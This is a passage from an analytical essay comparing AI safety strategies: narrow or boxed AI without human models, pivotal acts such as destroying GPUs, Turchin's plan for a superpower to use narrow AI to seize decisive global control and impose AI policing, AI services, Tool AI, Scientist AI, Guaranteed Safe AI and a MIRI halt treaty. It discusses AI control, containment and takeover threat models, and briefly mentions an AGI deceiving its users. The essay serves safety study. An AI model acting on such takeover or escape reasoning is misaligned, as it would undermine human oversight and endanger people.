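He described two of them. In the first, one developer gets far ahead of everyone else, performs a pivotal act with an AI that does not model people, and can then keep more useful but riskier systems out of the world. In the second, countries agree not to build dangerous AI and enforce the agreement. When Shah later reviewed the post, he asked for concrete examples of how people could use an AGI without human models to make the future go well. He knew of only two, had serious qualms about both, and did not know whether anyone endorsed them as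 plans.

### Which theorem would help?

A theorem prover's output is easy to describe and check, but somebody has to name a theorem whose proof would change the world. Garrabrant could do this only for an imaginary world with different laws of physics, where reversing one particular hash would unlock unlimited computing power. (A hash function scrambles data in a way that is very hard to reverse.) Computer science alone might be enough to save humanity there. He used the example to argue that whether a narrow solution is possible depends on facts about the world, not on the nature of intelligence. That seems right, but the example gives no reason to think that a narrow solution exists in the real world.

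A prover could help make software secure. In 2009, researchers in Australia announced a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, met its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, the proof had about 200,000 lines, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. A superhuman prover might do the same for the programs that run power grids and banks, and for those that confine AI systems. People would still have to write the specifications, replace the old software and stop giving away their passwords. Even perfectly secure software would not prevent a company from building a dangerous AI.

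A theorem about AI itself would be closer to what people need. Ideally, it would state that a certain design never does serious harm, but nobody can yet define "serious harm" formally. A reader of an online discussion about pivotal acts suggested having a boxed AI write a textbook on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. The AI would do the equivalent of twenty years' work by ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao, and today's experts would check the result. The reader thought this would probably solve alignment.

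The experts would still have to judge whether the textbook defined safety correctly, since developers might otherwise rely on valid proofs about the wrong property. Much of AI safety theory also concerns agents and what they would do to reach their goals, but Garrabrant and Shah both wanted to keep this kind of system from reasoning about agents. Such a system may therefore be least suited to proving the most valuable theorems.

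### Brain scanning and emulation

Garrabrant's own example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan brains, and run an enormous number of human emulations. An emulation is a program that reproduces a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person would.

The AI would design the scanner and perhaps the computers. In the discussion afterwards, Donald Hobson suggested stating the problem without mentioning people, as extracting as much relevant information as possible from an arbitrary lump of biochemicals. A system could work on this with knowledge of chemistry and optics but none of psychology.

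Emulations might help because they could do directly what one of the main proposals for safe AI, iterated distillation and amplification, tries to imitate. Under this proposal, developers train an AI to imitate a person who has earlier versions of the AI as assistants, and repeat this many times. The ideal is a person who can pass parts of a hard question to copies of themselves, who can pass smaller parts to further copies. A trained imitation may go wrong in ways its developers don't notice. With emulations, developers could run actual copies of the person, which Garrabrant considered much safer. Hobson asked why anyone would bother with this structure when they could put copies of AI safety researchers in a virtual village and let them work for a hundred years while five minutes passed outside. The village would have to run about ten million times faster than real time.

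People would have to build the scanner, choose whom to copy, check that the copies were sane and decide how far to trust them. The participants disagreed about how far the copies could be trusted. Hobson thought a small group of copies would probably keep human values, but strange ideas might spread and take over in a very large group. Another participant thought the original arrangement, in which people consulted copies, was quite unlikely to preserve human values.

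Joe Collman raised a more basic difficulty, which is that the person inside the system might not do what the user asks. If someone asks whether the system likes bananas, the person inside, who cares about the world and has almost unlimited help available, might ignore the question and explain how to save lives. Shah replied that the system's designers would want a person who tried to do what the user asked. But a person conscientious enough to trust with so much power might also refuse some requests, and the users would have to know in advance which ones.

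Recent progress makes emulation look more feasible, though still remote. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simplified simulation based on it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when the fly tastes sugar or water. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, which took up 1.6 petabytes of data. A human brain has more than a million times that volume, so a scan at the same level of detail would take up more than 1.6 million petabytes. Even that scan would not record everything that determines how the neurons behave.

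Narrow AI already does much of the tracing of cells through brain images. Better systems should speed this up, but they would not by themselves speed up the microscopes. There is also a danger that scientists would learn enough about how brains work to help a company build a brain-like AI long before anyone could emulate a person.

### Advanced manufacturing

For atomically precise manufacturing, the system would design machines that place atoms and provide instructions for building the first one with existing tools. Engineers would have to build it and find and correct the errors in the simulations. If they succeeded, they could make better medicines, computers and weapons, and would face Kumar and Garrabrant's question again.

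Ben Pace, another participant, thought that advanced technology would obviously help its owners strategically. He compared them to someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800. Shah asked for a convincing story of how this would happen, because he thought it would be hard to turn an invention into control over the world's future without already being a major power. Hobson imagined a magic map that destroyed any city he touched. He could not see how to use it to take over the world without massive collateral damage, and doubted that he could do it even with that damage. Pace suggested that the inventors could instead provide so much value that they end up in charge.

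The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports Shah and Hobson. After 1945 the United States was the strongest country in the world and the only one with the bomb, but this advantage did not keep a determined rival, the Soviet Union, from testing its own in August 1949. American intelligence had expected the advantage to last longer and had considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

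### The Narrow AI Nanny

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin proposes acting directly against the rivals. He assumes that nobody knows how to make a safe superintelligence and that somebody will build an unsafe one unless a power with worldwide reach prevents it. He also thinks giving up powerful AI altogether would be unsafe, since humanity may need it to guard against other dangers such as engineered diseases. His solution is to use systems without general intelligence that get their power from huge amounts of data and other resources.

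The plan has two steps. In the first, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world. Turchin thinks the US National Security Agency and the Chinese government are the most likely candidates. The systems would break codes, find the enemy's hidden missiles, plan campaigns and design weapons. His historical example is the machine Alan Turing designed to break the German Enigma cipher. The superpower might not have to fight, because a credible demonstration that it could disarm its enemies might persuade them to accept inspections.

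In the second step, the superpower sets up a global AI police force, a surveillance system that finds and stops anyone trying to build a dangerous AI.

*Narrow AI Nanny* acknowledges several weaknesses in the first step. To plan a nuclear war as AlphaZero plans a game, an AI would need a nearly perfect model of the world, which Turchin considers unlikely without general AI. The advantage might last no more than a year. Its owners might not know they had it, because rivals would hide their capabilities, so the owners would first need to spy on everyone. Turchin also expects that the smaller the lead, the riskier and more violent the attempt to use it could become.

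The second step gives up most of what made narrow AI attractive. A police system that predicts who will break the rules has to model people and operate almost everywhere in the real world. It might also create a permanent tyranny severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Turchin calls the plan "dangerous but realistic", though the danger is easier to believe than the realism. The first step could start a nuclear war if it failed, and people might have no way to remove the police once the second step succeeded.

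### Acting on a society the system cannot predict

Shah's main objection is that an AI without human models could not foresee how people would react to a pivotal act. He concluded that such an AI could only supply a special power, such as a new technology, for a plan that people had devised themselves. He found it hard to believe that this would work, but admitted that he had no strong argument beyond intuition.

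Suppose the AI designs a cheap device that disables the chips used to train large models. Before using it, people would have to judge whether other governments would treat this as an act of war, whether companies would hide their chips, and whether the public would support it. The AI could not help with any of these questions.

One reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's post replied that a pivotal act need not depend on affecting people in a particular way. The act could give humanity a technology, such as emulation, that helps it think carefully about what to do next. This is a fair answer for technologies that people would welcome, but it works less well for an act meant to stop unwilling developers, because their reaction decides whether the act succeeds.

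The users of a narrow AI could also consult human experts, or even a chatbot, about the politics without letting the system that designs the technology learn anything about people. Governments have long divided work this way, using physicists to design weapons and diplomats to predict how other countries will respond. Dividing the work would answer part of Shah's objection, though the plan would then depend on the accuracy of the political predictions. Shah said he would bet against the plan succeeding, but thought that 99% confidence in its failure was probably a bit too high.

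### What happens afterwards

Joe Collman pointed out that taking control of the world would not make it safe. Whoever was in charge would still have to prevent an AI catastrophe, which he thought was the difficult part. Garrabrant answered that emulation, for example, could replace a less safe way of building advanced AI with a safer one. His answer doesn't apply to the other candidates. For example, destroying every advanced chip would not teach a government how to build safe AI.

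An act that only delays dangerous AI also becomes harder to maintain over time. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed to build such an AI. After ten years, a developer would need about a thousandth of the original amount, and inspectors who once looked for giant data centres would have to find something that might fit in a basement. To maintain the delay, they would have to control research as well as chips.

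Delay is still valuable if people use the time well. Thirty more years might be enough for researchers to learn how to build AI safely, or for political institutions to prepare for it. If safety research stopped because the emergency seemed to be over, the act would have moved the danger to a later generation without reducing it.

### Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act exists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "there are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason is too weak to carry out a pivotal act. An AI that cannot do much is harmless, but it also cannot stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Stopping every other laboratory takes a great deal of power, and he thinks nothing with that much power is safe merely because of its limits.

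Yudkowsky's example of the power required is burning all GPUs, the chips that most developers use to train AI. He says he does not recommend this and offers it as a slight overestimate of what a pivotal act would take. Tiny machines would have to find the chips all over the world, in surroundings far too varied to reproduce in training. Developers also could not practise through a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice.

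He also argues that if a task were easy enough for a weak AI, people could probably do it now, and they cannot, because other developers oppose them and are about as capable. He adds that abilities extend beyond the task developers have in mind. For example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill.

The argument is convincing for systems that are weak at everything, but Garrabrant's proposal is for a system that is extremely strong at physics and engineering and lacks knowledge of people. A system can be strong in one domain and still be safe, as AlphaZero is, despite being far better at chess than any human. *AGI Ruin* says critics used to tell Yudkowsky that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how proteins fold, and that AlphaFold 2 has made this objection less common. But AlphaFold 2 is a narrow system that does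 not try to escape, so at least one problem that people once thought might be too hard for a superintelligence did not require general intelligence.

Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars partly applies here too. A system that could design machines to find and destroy chips could probably design machines to find and destroy people, even if it had no goal of doing so and no information about people except their chemistry. Its lack of information about psychology would not stop its operators, or a thief, from misusing the designs.

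There may be a range of capability in which an AI system is strong enough to be useful but still weak enough to contain safely. The reader who proposed the alignment textbook expected such a range to exist. Yudkowsky says, correctly, that there is no reason why it should. His best evidence against it is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act for years without finding one. That is a good reason for pessimism but not proof, particularly since few of those people knew what narrow systems would be able to do by now.

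### The harm in planning to act alone

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning such an act does damage long before anyone carries it out. He examined plans in which one developer uses AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, whether by hacking, sending out tiny robots to destroy hardware, running mass media campaigns or making threats.

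A group that expects to attack its neighbours will have trouble cooperating with them. As it grows, its members will also distrust each other more, since any new colleague might disagree with the plan or take the secret to a competitor. If the group gets the technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before someone can stop it. Other developers who hear about the plan will fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and are likely to race harder and take more risks.

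Critch agreed with the two premises that usually lead people to these plans: AGI could cause human extinction, and if the world allows many AGI projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He denied that the first safe developer must therefore destroy the others' hardware. He argued that long before this developer had AGI, it would have surprising capabilities that it could show to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the industry. He did think humanity should develop a way to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as a device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but that AGI developers should not be the ones who plan to build it.

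Critch's readers mostly agreed that the intention was harmful but doubted his alternative. One replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people favour unilateral acts because they have no way to make the United Nations care. Another told him to get governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, which should be far easier, before relying on them to control AI. A third saw a trade-off in which a group with more political skill needs less technical power, and vice versa. This seems to describe the choice better than either extreme. Critch developed the political side in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where he proposed that many people and institutions could achieve the same change together.

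Making the AI narrow removes only one of Critch's worries, that an AGI might deceive the people who use it for the attack. The others come from what the group intends to do, so they would apply just as much to a laboratory with a physics system.

Since 2025 rivals have had a more explicit reason to act against such a group first. According to The Washington Times (2025), "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others, proposed that countries should deter each other over AI as they did over nuclear weapons in the Cold War. Under this strategy, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States would threaten retaliation against any rival AI project that upset the balance of power. It would make the threat credible by expanding its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rivals' programmes.

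This proposal is about superintelligence, but its reasoning applies to any project that could give one country control over the others. Turchin's first step is such a project, and it depends on secrecy, which the proposed surveillance is meant to defeat. A country that detected the project might attack it before it was finished. A laboratory that worked openly on brain scanning would give its rivals less reason to attack, but would also give them the technology.

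## Using many narrow systems while general AI is held back

The trajectory proposal can also be read as not requiring a pivotal act. People would use many limited AI systems to improve medicine, secure their software and make better decisions, while laws or treaties stopped anyone from building a general AI that nobody could control. No single system would have to save the world, but the restrictions would have to hold for years, perhaps decades.

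### Acceptable first, best later

The commenter who wanted the first powerful AI to aim for an acceptable trajectory, and leave the best one for later, also suggested how to find an acceptable one. In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, the engineers label some designs good and others bad. Many rules fit the same labels. One might describe what people approve of, and another what they would want on reflection. The commenter's system would look for a design that is good under every plausible rule, rather than relying on the most probable one. The engineers could hold back half of the rules to test the result. People's real preferences need not be among the rules, as long as every design that is bad by those preferences is also bad under at least one rule.

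Many rules, like several safeguards used at once, protect people much less if they fail together, and rules learned from the same labels may miss the same cases. A system with many rules may also be so cautious that it rejects everything.

For a whole society, the same approach favours choices that people with different values can live with and can later reverse. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, uses similar reasoning to argue for delaying general AI. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that if general AI has benefits that simpler tools cannot provide, people can build it once they know how to do so safely, but nobody can undo a fatal mistake. He admits that cures for diseases would arrive later and calls this a real drawback, which makes his argument weaker for someone who is dying now than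 for humanity as a whole.

### AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from how developers produce AI systems and what tasks the systems perform, whereas earlier writers on superintelligence had usually imagined a single mind pursuing goals. He called the AI systems services. According to *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service might translate one contract within an hour on a fixed number of machines and then stop.

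A drug company could use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are toxic and a third to schedule laboratory tests, with chemists deciding what to do at each stage. Developers could also build agents, but *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler's view that agents are not "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

For this to keep people safe, the limits must apply to the whole combination as well as each part. Suppose the scheduling program calls the other services again whenever the results are poor, and buys more computing time when it runs out. The program as a whole would then pursue its goal without limit, even though each call is bounded. People must also be content with services. Even if services could do all the economy's productive work, somebody might still want an agent that made money for its owner by any means it could find.

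Developers have since departed from what Drexler's picture suggests, training one general-purpose model and adapting it to thousands of tasks rather than training a separate system for each. A translation service and a coding service may run on the same model, which contains far more knowledge than either job requires. Developers can still limit the model's time and resources, but then only instructions and permissions keep it narrow, and developers can change those in a minute.

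### Strong tools without general agents

Aguirre would restrict systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general and AlphaGo is highly capable, but none of them has all three properties. A self-driving car is autonomous and drives well, but it can only drive. Aguirre calls systems that lack the full combination Tool AI. He does not claim that they are all safe, and he compares a tool to a chainsaw and a general agent to a pet tiger.

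His plan relies partly on limiting computing power, which he measures in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Governments would at first cap the total that goes into a model's output at 10^27 operations, and the speed at which the model runs at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at the maximum speed would reach the cap on total operations in 116 days.

The plan would also make developers of systems that combine all three properties strictly liable for harm, meaning that they would have to pay even if they had been careful. They could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or otherwise controllable. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose not to build full AGI, since their own leaders would bear some of the risk. Later, regulators would license systems and require stronger evidence of safety for more capable ones.

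Governments could probably control the chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced ones, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Security features like those in phones could also make chips stop working unless they regularly received permission. An inspector could check where a chip is by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away.

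Computing power is a less reliable guide to what a system can do, because the amount needed for a given performance can fall over time. Aguirre cites research in which it fell by a factor of 2.5 each year for image recognition. If the same were true of the most capable systems, 10^27 operations would achieve after five years what had previously taken almost 10^29. He accepts that governments might have to lower or replace the limit on computing.

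He also concedes that the three properties are hard to separate, because improving one tends to improve the others. It may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues propose a Scientist AI that would be intelligent but have no goals. Its only actions would be to estimate probabilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act.

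The system combines a world model, which proposes theories that explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to simple ones that fit the data well. If two theories are equally probable, and a new factory has a 20% chance of poisoning a river according to one and no chance according to the other, the system's estimate is 10%. An ordinary neural network might rely only on the second theory and report no danger.

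Language models learn to imitate people, including people with selfish or dishonest aims. Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, the system records that the engineer wrote this and treats the bridge's safety as a separate question. Answering that question may require working out whether the engineer was careless or had a reason to lie, which takes a great deal of knowledge about people. Bengio and his colleagues in effect accept the preferences claim and try to make that knowledge harmless.

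*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that this could work. The main requirement is that training never reward a prediction for its effects. Training would not, for example, reward a forecaster for frightening people into staying home to make its forecast of empty streets come true.

The system would also check its own answers before releasing them. If p is the predicted probability of a specified harm when it answers and q the probability when it does not, it stays silent when:

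log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)) > α

People choose the threshold α. If answering carries a risk of one in 1,000 and staying silent carries a risk of one in 10,000, the left side is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms), so any α below that would block the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they argue that such predictors are rare and that nothing in the training favours them. The claim that they are rare is the most doubtful part, because the errors may share a cause. If a disaster required fifty particular errors, each with an independent 10% chance of arising, all fifty would occur together once in 10^50 cases, but a single flaw that made the system misjudge one kind of harm might produce them all.

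Nobody has built the full system. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. The 2025 proposal would have another copy of Scientist AI check for this, and would require that copy to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which seems wise because nobody has tested the design at full scale.

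### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the history of bridge building to argue that developers of powerful AI should provide guarantees like those engineers provide for bridges. Engineers usually want more evidence of a bridge's safety than that it hasn't fallen down yet. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

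Their design combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For an AI that controls the pumps at a reservoir, the world model describes mathematically how rain, pumps and faulty sensors affect the water level. The specification might require the chance of an overflow to be below one in a million per year. The verifier then proves that the controller meets this requirement in the model. Another AI can write the controller and search for the proof, and the engineers don't need to trust either AI if a simple program can check the proof.

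The proof applies only to the model of the reservoir. If the engineers forgot to include that branches can block the outlet, the reservoir could overflow even though the proof was valid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every relevant effect and, where possible, to overestimate the danger. A model that predicts well on average may not be enough. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that a system that predicts accurately can still be unsafe, because errors in its observations, memory or control can lead to dangerous decisions.

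The reservoir's controller needs to know almost nothing about people, but a self-driving car needs to know a good deal. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which could invalidate an earlier safety test. A specification that forbids harm to people also needs formal definitions of harm and of causing it. How much risk to accept is a question of preferences, which the designers would ideally leave to public deliberation. People would then write the preferences into a document they can inspect, which would make an independent audit easier than if the system had inferred them.

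Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI, since 2024. It originally planned to fund specialised AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools, but David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled this work. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that four or five general models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without the agency's help.

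His successor, Nora Ammann, described the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She reports that the programme had moved £18 million from training AI to building the tools. It had also aimed to create a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in 2027.

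A safety programme with money set aside for specialised systems decided that general ones would soon do the job, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to rely on narrow AI. But a proof checker also makes a general system less dangerous to use, because people can restrict which of its outputs they accept, whatever knowledge it contains. Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She also says that how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

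### An agreement to stop

Better tools would not prevent a company from building something uncontrollable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could train smaller systems freely and keep using existing ones. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also suggested limiting computing power.

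The ban would start at a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale.

The agreement would require anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did half a quadrillion useful operations per second, together they would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the ban threshold. A secret project would therefore have to combine many small clusters or find much more efficient methods. The agreement also restricts research on such methods, but inspectors would have more trouble enforcing that restriction because developing a new algorithm does not require a building full of chips.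 They would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other things.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for an agreement. An agreement would also give up useful AI, end the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, although they think fewer than the present course does.

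MIRI's case for a halt draws on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's argument into separate claims. To justify a treaty, a government would need to believe that superintelligence threatens a catastrophe, that a treaty is the best way to avert it, and that it is needed now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the last two claims far less fully than for the first.

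### How far these proposals are from confinement

The next table compares the proposals by what they restrict and what they leave open.

| Proposal | What people restrict | Contact with the world | Knowledge of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | The time, resources and scope of each task | Whatever the task requires | Whatever the task requires |
| Tool AI | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Allowed, sometimes without supervision | Allowed |
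| Scientist AI | Goals, and actions other than answering | Very broad in training, narrow in action | Extensive |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Behaviour that breaks a specification | Often direct control of equipment | Little for a reservoir, much for a car |
| MIRI's agreement | Large training runs and some research | Existing uses continue | Existing models keep what they have learned |

None of these proposals requires strict confinement. Proof-checked software comes closest, since a program and its proof can both lie inside a formal domain. The other proposals give up most of the protection that AlphaGo Zero has and try to replace it with limits on a system's goals, permitted actions, or size. They mostly try to manage the commenter's dilemma rather than avoid it.

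### Whether tools stay tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI for overlooking a simple way to make AI safer, which was to build it as a tool. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a far more intelligent program could work the same way.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools. An agent can act without waiting for a person's permission. It may also become more intelligent than a tool, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time.

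People can easily underestimate how much waiting for human approval slows an AI agent. An agent working alone would finish a job of a thousand one-second steps in about 17 minutes. If a person spent one minute approving each step, the job would take about 17 hours and occupy the person for nearly all of that time. Approving a hundred steps at a time would be faster, but the person would probably read them less carefully.

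Gwern has been largely right about work on computers. Bengio and his colleagues report that the leading companies were concentrating on general agents by early 2025. Ammann cites a more recent test in which one such agent, Claude Opus 4.6, rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own. The testers estimated that this would have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks. A customer who insisted on approving every edit would lose much of the benefit.

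Agents have less of an advantage where acting is a small part of the work. AlphaFold, for example, would not predict a protein's shape any better if it could order laboratory supplies. A system that chose its own experiments might learn faster, as Gwern argued, but Bengio and colleagues think that Scientist AI could design experiments from its probability estimates without pursuing a goal. Scientists could then decide which ones to run, and an hour's discussion would hardly delay an experiment that takes a week.

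Where speed matters, companies are unlikely to keep their systems passive just because it is safer. This is a good argument for Aguirre's liability rules, which would make a general agent more expensive to own. To change companies' behavior, the added expense would have to outweigh the value of finishing weeks of work in far less time.

### Whether a law can tell narrow from general

Regulators can measure computing power more easily than generality, but the amount of computing used to train a system often doesn't match how general it is. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, according to Aguirre, so it would fall far below any of the proposed limits. But ESM3, a protein model announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations. That is slightly above the threshold for MIRI's ban, so a larger successor would need an exception even though it works only on proteins.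 GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, took about 3 × 10^23 and would need only approval and monitoring.

This matters less to Scher and colleagues than to someone who wants to ban every general system. They want to prevent superintelligence, and GPT-3 is far from it. But the same amount of computing produces a more capable model every year, so they expect to have to revise the thresholds.

European law considers both computing power and capabilities when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as forecasting the weather or playing chess, does not count, however large it is. This seems a sensible way to handle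 clear cases, although the law mostly imposes duties on general-purpose models and does not hold them back. Aguirre complains that the law has little power over American companies, exempts military AI and does not prohibit AGI.

Specialised versions of general models are harder to classify. A company may sell one as a legal assistant, but fine-tuning does not make a general model narrow, as the experiments with insecure code showed. A regulator who looked only at the advertised purpose would call the assistant narrow. To check, the regulator would need to test it on unrelated subjects and find out how the company trained it.

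Autonomy is even harder to regulate, because a customer can add it after the sale by writing a short program that repeatedly prompts a passive model for the next step. If the law exempts passive systems from strict liability, that exemption should also depend on how easily someone else could make them active.

Even a perfect test for generality would not identify every dangerous system. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, was also stricter about biological models. It required companies to report on most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

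### Measured results in defence and judgement

Software security offers the best evidence that limited uses of AI can make the world safer. In HACMS, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, testers tried for a long time to break into real systems, including a piloted helicopter, but could not breach the verified components. One of those components was seL4. Its proof took years of work that few organisations can spare, so Ammann hopes AI will do most of this kind of work.

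In late 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once had dedicated wires but now often send data over the internet. In May 2026 the agency still had money to allocate for applications, so it is too early to judge whether the programme can deliver this.

Programs that find and repair software flaws have produced results sooner. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of a competition in which AI systems searched widely used software without human help. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. Two months later, DeepMind reported that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to public software projects in six months.

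The numbers are encouraging, but the systems were not narrow, since the competitors combined conventional testing programs with general-purpose language models and CodeMender uses a version of Gemini. Attackers can use the same methods, and the eleven planted flaws that the systems found but did not repair would have been as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Defenders can search their own programs before releasing them, but they lose much of this advantage if they are slow to install the repairs.

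AI may also help people make decisions together. In 2024 DeepMind reported in *Science* on a system that read a group's opinions on a divisive question and drafted a statement the group might support. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. A similar system could help with the specifications for Guaranteed Safe AI, since Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable.

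Yet a mediator of this kind predicts what people will endorse, which makes it a model of human approval. It has the weakness that Kumar and Garrabrant described in the transit example, because a statement may win support by being vague or flattering. People could check its statements against other evidence, for instance by asking participants a month later whether they still agree. They cannot avoid this problem by keeping the system ignorant about people, because its job is to predict their reactions.

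### Who gains power from strong tools

A person who wants to make chemical weapons today has to find several chemists and persuade them to commit a crime. Aguirre worries that a capable and perfectly loyal AI would remove this obstacle. He would restrict which powerful systems developers may publish, because users can usually strip the safeguards from a system they can download. But if only a few companies and governments can use the strongest tools, they gain power over everyone else, so the rules needed to keep these tools from criminals are nearly the opposite of those needed to keep them from would-be tyrants.

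Enforcement also concentrates power. Aguirre admits that controlling computing power would look much like nationalising it, though he thinks this is safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI. Whoever could switch off any large group of chips could stop a dangerous project, or shut down a newspaper's data centre before an election. Aguirre would reduce this danger by having several authorities share control, so that a chip would need permission from, say, three out of five of them.

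Narrow systems could also weaken ordinary people's position without being misused. Drexler expected AI services to automate human tasks gradually but perhaps thoroughly. If they did, people could lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, even without a general agent. Neither a ban on superintelligence nor a proof that each service met its specification would prevent this. Governments would have to protect people's influence by other means, such as voting rights that rulers cannot ignore and part ownership of the machines.

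MIRI's agreement raises the same question between countries. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs it, and others might join later. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, as it may have to whenever researchers find a more efficient way to train AI. Most of the world would then live under limits that two governments set and could change without asking anyone else.
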